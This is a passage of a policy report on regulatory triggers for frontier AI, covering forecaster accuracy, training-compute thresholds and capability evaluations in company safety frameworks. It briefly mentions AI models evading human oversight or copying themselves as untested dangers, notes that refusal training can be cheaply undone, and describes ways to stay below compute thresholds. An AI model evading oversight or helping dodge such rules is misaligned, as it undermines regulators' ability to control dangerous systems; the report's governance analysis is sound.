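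The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it does not show how much current ones would help. After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if repeated in 2030. They may have overcorrected, given how fast models have improved on other tasks.

### The expert panel and the forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the institute has also run monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces these surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compare some of the answers with later results. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer and member of the panel, scored a wider range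 of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed predictions from their own scenario and from a separate forecasting survey. The table includes LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

| Quantity | Forecasters | Expected | Observed | Source |
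|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Panel experts, late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Forecasting Research Institute |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Panel experts, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| FrontierMath | Todd, for the panel | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
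| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| SWE-bench Verified | AI 2025 survey | 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |

The coding result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had 15 hard problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. Still, the median expert had forecast that score for the end of 2030.

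The panellists again failed to notice existing capabilities when they forecast time horizons. Their survey opened on 20 April, when the longest published horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half. AISI was already testing Claude Mythos Preview that month, but METR did not publish its measurement of the model until 8 May. The panellists' forecast for December was therefore close to what an existing model could already do.

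Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even in the summer of 2026, after years of rapid progress, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

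Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. By early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. AI company leaders also tended to predict advances too early. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and the share of work tasks done with AI's help.

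Richardson advised correcting for a forecaster's consistent errors. A regulator could reasonably bring forward the dates that experts give for benchmark results, but past errors are not a reliable guide to how far. The experts' dates were about five years too late for hard coding problems and months too late for time horizons, while respondents to another survey gave dates that were too early for SWE-bench. Forecasters also adjust, so a fixed correction could make good new forecasts worse. Todd's forecasts, for example, became more accurate after 2025, once it was clear that the faster trend since 2024 had continued.

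Asking forecasters for probabilities across the whole range of dates would help more than asking only for a median date. A regulator with a low cost-loss ratio needs to know the chance that a capability will arrive before new duties can take effect. A median date of 2030 is compatible with either a 1% or a 20% chance that the capability will arrive next year.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happened by 2050, the experts put the chance of it happening by 2031 at 25%, which makes the overall chance by 2031 about 16%. The median estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid.

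Mistakes about capabilities therefore lead to mistakes in estimates of harm. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress is either slow or rapid. A forecaster who thought rapid progress 10% likely would put the chance of that catastrophe at about 0.17%, and one who thought it 50% likely would put it at 0.54%. If experts underestimate how fast AI will improve, their unconditional estimates of risk will be too low even if they correctly judge the risk at each rate of progress.

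Regulators also have to check exactly what a survey asked. According to a discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of an early result because the question had asked participants to predict the panel's later judgment rather than give the probability of the event itself. In another case, the experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute's staff did not count this as such a restriction because the models were already on the market.

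### How well AI systems forecast

Human panels could not easily give a regulator new estimates every week, so the accuracy of AI forecasters matters for any trigger that depends on frequent updates. The institute's ForecastBench tests them on yes-or-no questions, half from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by Metaculus and others, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025 and the best AI model had 0.101 (lower is better). By then, the median member of the public had fallen to 22nd place.

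In a new analysis of the ForecastBench data, published in June 2026, Abaluck found that the best AI models were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters. The human forecasts all came from one set of questions in July 2024, and no AI model had answered questions throughout the period since. Abaluck therefore linked the 2024 results to later ones through Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, using six rounds in which both took part and GPT-4.1 consistently scored 0.015 better. To avoid rewarding luck, Abaluck also tracked the model that would have been picked as the best from earlier results.

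AI forecasters do better in newer results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the institute's July finding that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable. The October 2025 trend had pointed to parity in November 2026, so AI forecasters improved slightly faster than expected. This result may differ from Abaluck's partly because people count different systems. Alexander says the leading AI forecasters are usually specialised systems built around general models, and that the general models are about six months behind.

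Metaculus found a similar change in its contests between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI "bots". The bot team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, where a negative score means that the bots did worse. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team had almost caught up by the spring of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the team's score as −1.25 that spring and −0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is far too small to tell which side was better. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so a regulator would have to choose its forecasters carefully.

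These contests are good evidence because nobody knew the answers when the forecasts were made. Earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters mostly relied on backtesting, or asking a model about events that have already happened. The model may have seen the answer in its training data, or may find it in a search result with the wrong date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputed some claims about AI overtaking people in early 2026. However, Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and its piece came out before the ForecastBench parity result.

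An AI regulator would ask different questions from those about elections or share prices. Abaluck's proposed trigger needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a disaster if a company releases a particular model. Alexander reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters, but a proper benchmark is some months away.

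A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. Disasters might be more likely in years when a government tightens its AI rules, because governments tighten rules when they see danger coming. A regulator who took that forecast as advice would conclude that the rules caused the disasters. To learn whether a rule helps, a forecaster must compare cases that differ only in the rule. The institute is testing whether AI systems can do this in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one decision changed.

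Like people, AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Replacing a human panel with equally accurate AI forecasters would give a regulator faster and cheaper updates, but the forecasts might still be too low. Abaluck suggests checking for this error before relying on AI forecasters, by giving them inside information from AI companies and seeing whether they predict the performance of unreleased models better than superforecasters or prediction markets do.

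## Training compute as a trigger

A regulator has to rely on somebody's judgment to predict how capable next year's models will be. It can more easily find out how much compute a developer will use to train its next model, because the developer has to plan that before training starts. Compute is therefore the earliest signal about any single model. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

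Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the most suitable measure for a first look at new models. It is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training. Research on scaling laws has found that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. People rely more heavily on capable models, so more is at stake if those models fail. Compute is also expensive, so few small companies would reach a threshold. Companies that rent out computing hardware can check a developer's figure without learning how the model works. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will usually get a weaker model.

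Test results and user numbers are better indicators of a model's danger than training compute, but they come too late for a first screening. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only as an "initial filter" to select models for closer examination.

### Estimating training compute

For most large language models, the estimate needs only two numbers. If $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on, then training compute is roughly

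$$C \approx 6ND$$

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

which is nearly four times the EU threshold. The same example appears in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Their more detailed calculation comes to $4.06 \times 10^{25}$, a difference of only about 6%. Meta could have done the simple sum before it began training. With the same data, any model with more than about 107 billion parameters would exceed the threshold.

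The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they run and the share of that speed they achieve in practice, which is usually between 20% and 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, they would have passed the EU threshold on day 18 and reached $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations in about 67 days. An outsider who knows the size of the cluster and how long it ran can therefore make a reasonable estimate without knowing the model's design.

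Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average where developers had published enough to use both. They propose that providers report both figures, so that the regulator could spot a mistake or an omission from a large gap between them.

Outside estimates are much rougher when developers publish little. Epoch AI then often estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute was known. An error of that size would still leave xAI's Grok-3, at $4.6 \times 10^{26}$, well above the EU threshold, but it could put Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at $1.6 \times 10^{25}$, on either side. Cloud companies have better records, though Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Act gives regulators the authority to demand them.

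People also disagree about what counts as training. Heim and Koessler would count only the initial training on text, partly because other developers may fine-tune the same model many times. A recital of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, would count all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, but not abandoned experiments or synthetic data that could be reused for other models. The change of view reflects the growing use of compute in post-training, the stages that follow initial training. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of initial training. DeepSeek later used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

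### How much warning it gives

Erben and colleagues suggest that providers should first notify the Commission when they commit computing resources to a training run, typically three to four weeks before training begins. They would send more detail when training ends and again when the model is final. Since large runs usually last two to four months, the Commission would hear about a model roughly three to five months before its initial training finished.

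The hypothetical regulator described earlier, who needed a year to decide, legislate and wait for companies to comply, would still act too late. But if the duties are already law, a few months is enough time to book evaluators and prepare tests. Erben and colleagues caution that the first notice would be of limited use for assessing risk, because there would not yet be a model to test.

Data centre construction gives an earlier but less specific warning. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the time needed to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years, and Epoch tracks construction using satellite images and permits. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. At 40% of top speed, the site could perform about $10^{28}$ operations in 90 days, a thousand times the EU threshold. A regulator can therefore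 estimate more than a year ahead how large a training run a company could carry out at one site, but not whether the company will use the site for one enormous run, for many experiments or for serving customers.

### Getting the same ability from less compute

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that better training methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective every year. At that rate, an ability that takes $10^{25}$ operations today would take about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ in two years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4, so another developer could have matched it about nine months later without exceeding the EU threshold.

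Gundlach and colleagues also argue that extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements. They use the scaling law

$$L = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155}$$

in which raising compute from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ operations lowers the loss by 0.125, while raising it from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ lowers it by only 0.043. Cheaply trained models would then gradually catch up with expensive ones, and compute would reveal less about which models were most capable. The evidence for this is mixed. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by their number of parameters, the gap between small and large ones seemed to be steady or growing. They also acknowledge that reinforcement learning could change the pattern, and a small difference in loss can still matter in a task with many steps.

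Developers can also reduce training compute by using an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that methods such as distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, can save up to about 90% of the compute. A model that would take $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train from scratch might then need only $5 \times 10^{24}$, half the EU threshold. They recommend that regulators account for this saving when calculating a model's compute.

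Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically under 1% of the amount used for initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Erben and colleagues describe a model with only 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% more compute. Fine-tuning usually improves particular skills more than general ability, but that is still a problem for a regulator worried about one particular skill.

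Finally, a model can do better if it uses more compute each time it runs, for example by reasoning for longer or making many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute at this stage can replace about 99% of training compute, though they warn that such figures come from experiments designed for other purposes. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an ability that would otherwise take $10^{26}$ training operations needs only $10^{24}$. Ansari also found that the AI Act, a US executive order that has since been revoked, and an emerging British code of practice attach no duties to the compute a model uses when it runs.

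This method makes every answer more expensive. A company serving millions of people would rarely pay hundreds of times more per answer, but a criminal group that needs one working cyberattack might. The danger from a model below the threshold therefore depends partly on how much its users can spend. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control models as they run, and found that 15 already have a basis in commercial technology. None would be adequate against a government that has advanced capabilities and runs the model itself.

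### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to train each generation of GPT with roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ operations to continue the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released months earlier. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

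Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute for initial training as for post-training. The reinforcement-learning methods behind reasoning models made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could cut initial training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a company could spend $20 million on initial training instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure is rough and varies between benchmarks.

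OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were catching up. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. A threshold for the final training run would not include the compute used for experiments, and Erben and colleagues would exclude abandoned experiments from the count.

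GPT-5 may still have exceeded the EU threshold, since GPT-4.5 was probably well above it. But a regulator who ranked the two models by compute would have put GPT-5, the better model, below GPT-4.5. Other leading models followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, although the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

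Erben and colleagues had said that a similar development would make compute thresholds useless for prevention. If companies kept their existing models and improved them through post-training that used little compute, abilities could advance a great deal while total compute barely changed. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this at the time. Their expert group finished its work in June 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

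The break from the trend may be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon make up a large share of total training compute, and further growth would again require bigger budgets. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. According to its November 2026 figures, training compute for the leading language models has still grown fivefold a year since 2020, although a long-run average can obscure a year or two in which the best models did not follow the trend.

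### How many models exceed a fixed threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates were trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations. It rates only nine of those estimates as high-precision. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't confidently rule them out. The list stops in mid-2025 and omits GPT-5, so the true number is now almost certainly higher.

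Some trade reports make the growth in the number of such models look more sudden than it was. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) states that the count rose from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks, but Epoch AI's data already contained around 20 at the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025. The Tech Jacks Solutions report also gives the annual growth in frontier training compute as 44-fold, while Epoch AI's figure is fivefold.

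The number of models above compute thresholds will keep growing if companies continue to build bigger clusters. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many will exceed various thresholds by 2028. They project that the world's total AI compute will grow about fourfold a year. They assume that 30% to 40% of it goes to training models for release, and divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar forecast by projecting investment, hardware prices and the number of notable models. The ranges below are Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals and the results of Epoch AI's pessimistic and optimistic scenarios.

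| Threshold | Forecast | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ operations | Kumar and Manning, total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| $10^{26}$ operations | Kumar and Manning, total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| $10^{26}$ operations | Epoch AI, total by the start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| $10^{26}$ operations | Epoch AI, total by 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |
| One-tenth of the largest run so far | Kumar and Manning, new models each year | 14–16 | 6–35 |

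The two forecasts for $10^{26}$ operations agree fairly well. Steady growth between Epoch AI's figures for 2027 and 2030 would give a little over 100 models at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. However, the forecasts are not fully independent, because both use Epoch AI's database. Erben and colleagues also used it but were far less certain. Across their predictions for three dates up to August 2026, the intervals for the number of models above $10^{25}$ operations ranged from 25 to 2,007.

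None of these figures forecasts how many models will be legally subject to the EU's stricter duties. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will never go on sale in Europe, and that video generators may not count as general-purpose models. But the database leaves out many less prominent models, and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own. Epoch AI counts a model and its post-trained versions as one, although a post-trained version can be much more capable than the original.

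A fixed threshold also gives less warning as hardware improves. Lee (2025) calculated in December that one site could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs every month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Epoch AI expected another site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. If it were used entirely to train one model, that site could pass $10^{25}$ operations in about an hour and a half. Companies had to plan to reach the threshold when it took months on their best hardware, but once it takes an afternoon, they could reach it in a routine experiment.

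### Fixed and relative thresholds

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ operations because they thought the lower figure would include too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to examine properly. Epoch AI's central forecast is that about 30 models will have exceeded $10^{26}$ operations by the start of 2027, so even the higher threshold would soon need raising.

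Erben and colleagues propose reviewing the threshold twice a year. The regulator would consider how many models exceed it, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. It would also allow for growth before the next review. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it roughly doubles in six months, so the regulator would set the threshold about twice as high as current models alone would suggest. Publishing expected ranges for future thresholds would help companies plan training runs that last several months. Erben and colleagues also lean towards having a permanent expert body watch developments between reviews. The EU threshold is still $10^{25}$ FLOP.

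A relative threshold would adjust automatically as the largest training run grew. One set at a tenth of that run would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, close to the number Erben and colleagues want. But companies would find planning harder, because a competitor's run could change their duties. A leading company could also influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose its compute. And the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed the run for Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. A company may well have completed a larger run without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate its size.

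The biggest problem with a relative threshold is that dangerous models can fall below it. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If the largest run grew fivefold each year, the threshold would reach $1.25 \times 10^{27}$ after two years, and a new model trained with $10^{27}$ operations would be exempt. If training also became 2.8 times as efficient each year, the exempt model would be equivalent to one trained today with about $8 \times 10^{27}$ operations, 16 times as many as Grok 4 used.

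A regulator worried about a particular level of ability would instead need to lower the threshold, from $10^{25}$ to about $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations within three years, to keep up with the same gains in efficiency. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above $10^{23}$ operations in May 2025, so this could bring hundreds more models above the threshold, most of them harmless.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A rising threshold helps the regulator study the newest models and learn which abilities are coming, while a falling one helps it find every model that might have an ability known to be dangerous. Once such abilities spread to smaller models, Erben and colleagues would rely on other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort. That seems right for compute, provided those other rules exist.

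### Choosing which models to examine

Training compute is a poor guide to whether a model poses a particular danger. For example, the developers of ESM3, a model for designing proteins, trained it with about $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still put it in the stricter tier, because the Act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold and lists biological sequences among the data types it can consider. That argument depends on treating ESM3 as a general-purpose model, which is disputable. Epoch AI searched for biology models above $10^{25}$ operations and found none, so the threshold alone would have missed every specialised biology model known at the time.

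*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses compute for initial training as its main example of how a proxy can go wrong. The paper instead defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks. This definition can miss a model that does poorly on general benchmarks but is dangerous in one field. The paper therefore suggests that a regulator could set several thresholds, including some for specific risks, and cover any model that meets at least one. It also suggests letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions, which would reduce the harm done when a model is covered unnecessarily.

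Heim and Koessler would attach mostly light duties to the compute threshold, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. The test results would then help determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would also allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, if the regulator could remove them once they proved unnecessary. Their preference for light duties fits the earlier argument for attaching light measures to weak warnings.

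Misses are a more serious problem, because a regulator can't conclude from a low compute figure that it is safe not to act. A small model may have learnt from a larger one, may have received heavy post-training, or may be running with far more compute than usual. A regulator also can't tell from a high figure what to look for. A developer could use $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train a model mainly on virology or mainly on legal documents, and the regulator would receive the same figure either way.

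## Capability evaluations as a trigger

A regulator can learn much more about a model's dangers by testing it than by measuring its training compute, but only after the model has been built. Three experts have proposed that the EU combine each model's results on general benchmarks into a single score and compare it with a fixed threshold. AI companies instead name specific dangers in advance and test how close each new model has come to them. They gain some lead time by setting their warning thresholds below the dangerous level, and the EU also asks them, in its Code of Practice, to forecast when their models will reach the next level.

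### A single score for general ability

By the AI Act's definition, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, turns this definition into a numerical measure. It relies on the finding by Ruan and colleagues that a few general ability factors explain most of the differences between models.

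They collected the results of 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exams, with ten possible answers to each question. GPQA-diamond consists of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 of the hardest problems in the MATH set, and HumanEval of short programming problems. The researchers put the four sets of results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. It captured 69%. With each benchmark result written as a number from 0 to 1, the formula is

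$$\text{Score} = 2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27\,\text{GPQA-diamond} + 2.30\,\text{MATH-level-5} + 1.98\,\text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

Suppose a model gets 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 on the four benchmarks, in that order. Its combined score is 1.95 + 1.96 + 1.61 + 1.78 − 5.25, or about 2.05. Hobbhahn and colleagues use the 0.99 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative threshold, so this hypothetical model would count as having high-impact capabilities.

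To save money, a developer would start with MMLU-Pro and stop if the model scored below 65%. The developer would then run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with suggested cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that passed would take the remaining tests, which in the full version include software and machine-learning tasks that a model carries out as an agent.

The result depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Nine of the 33 models scored at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two would have reached a threshold set at the score of OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator. They used GPT-4o in an example from February 2025, but by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic.

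The score and the compute threshold would also select different models. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, although Meta used nearly four times the EU's threshold to train it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83 with about a third of the threshold. That estimate, about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, is based on DeepSeek's report that the model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A regulator who used the score alongside compute could catch an efficiently trained model that falls below the compute threshold.

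The overall ranking of models is much more reliable than the decision about any model close to the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have reached GPT-4o's score by correctly answering about three more of the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that random benchmark errors of five percentage points, a typical size, made only about 4% of pairs of models change places. But errors of that size typically shift a model's score by about 0.26, and four other models were within that distance of GPT-4o.

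The benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. A model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90, and once several models are close to that, the formula can't distinguish between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace a benchmark when the three best models come within one percentage point of its ceiling. They thought HumanEval might already be saturated by May 2025, before they had published the proposal. They recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months.

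Raising the threshold would remove some older models from the stricter tier. This fits the Act's definition, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. But as with a relative compute threshold, a model could leave the tier without becoming any less dangerous.

### Adding safety benchmarks

A high score for general ability does not show whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a weapon. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a dual trigger that would use both general and safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks test for particular dangers, for example by checking how often a model gives harmful answers.

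Every general-purpose model would first take cheap tests of general ability, along with simulated conversations designed to reveal signs of manipulation or loss of control. Models that score above the ability threshold, and models intended for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, would then take harder tests on subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons. The regulator would consider both sets of results when deciding whether a model belongs in the stricter tier.

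Considering safety results alongside general ability would probably reduce false alarms, because it would distinguish capable models with good safety results from those with bad ones. It would do less to catch dangerous models that the trigger misses. If a developer trained a modest general-purpose model heavily on virology, the model could fall below the ability threshold, raise no concerns in conversation and never be given the test that would reveal the danger.

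The tests are also at an early stage. Vanschoren describes those for cyberattacks as fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control as only beginning. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code of Practice lists. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. The sample exaggerates the gap, because MMLU alone supplied 59% of the questions and the study left out coding benchmarks. Still, a regulator could not build the second half of a dual trigger from the most popular public tests.

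Another limitation of safety benchmarks is that many measure what a model is willing to do. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the knowledge behind them. In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that people could almost certainly undo such training for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. A good result on a safety benchmark could therefore justify lighter duties for a model that people use only through its developer's service, but it would be a poor reason to relax the rules on protecting the weights from theft.

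### How companies set an early warning

Anthropic's 2023 policy shows the basic design of a company framework. It described abilities that would require stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One was the ability to substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level.

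A company can't test a model continuously while training it, because thorough tests take time and usually require fine-tuning. A model might pass the dangerous level between rounds of tests. Anthropic dealt with this by making its tests slightly easier than the dangerous task and repeating them whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as extra operations. At the growth rates given earlier for compute and training methods, it rises about 14-fold a year, so a fourfold increase takes a little over six months.

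This works only if the tests are easy enough that no model can go from failing them to being dangerous within a single interval. Anthropic found that hard to guarantee. In a review of the policy's first year, on the page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company wrote that the policy had called for a sixfold margin but that the tests in one domain had not been designed to provide it. The company could not confidently predict how much warning a test would give, so it had used rough estimates. It thought this posed little risk while abilities were improving smoothly.

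Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold interval and also required new tests after six months of improvements in elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic had lengthened this period from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. It set a fixed period because it had no way to measure how much prompts, tools and fine-tuning had improved a model. The policy also shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic, which had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

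The same policy required staff to estimate, each time they tested a model thoroughly, how much its results might improve before the next round. These were "informal" forecasts, and the company hoped to improve them until it could rely on them to judge risk.

Anthropic has since moved away from fixed tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, says that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it argues how dangerous its models are. The policy lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. It also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company no longer promises to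 follow on its own.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can depend on a forecast. A model can cross it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its normal rate, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

The wording of these thresholds changes often. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the fourth revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Some changes corrected ambiguities that readers had pointed out, but a trigger is not really fixed in advance if the company can rewrite it at any time.

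OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Critical models need safeguards during development as well as before release. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an "alert threshold" on the company's tests as an early warning that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing.

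### The forecasts that the Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than most company policies by requiring dates. Providers who sign its safety chapter must estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. Providers must also explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

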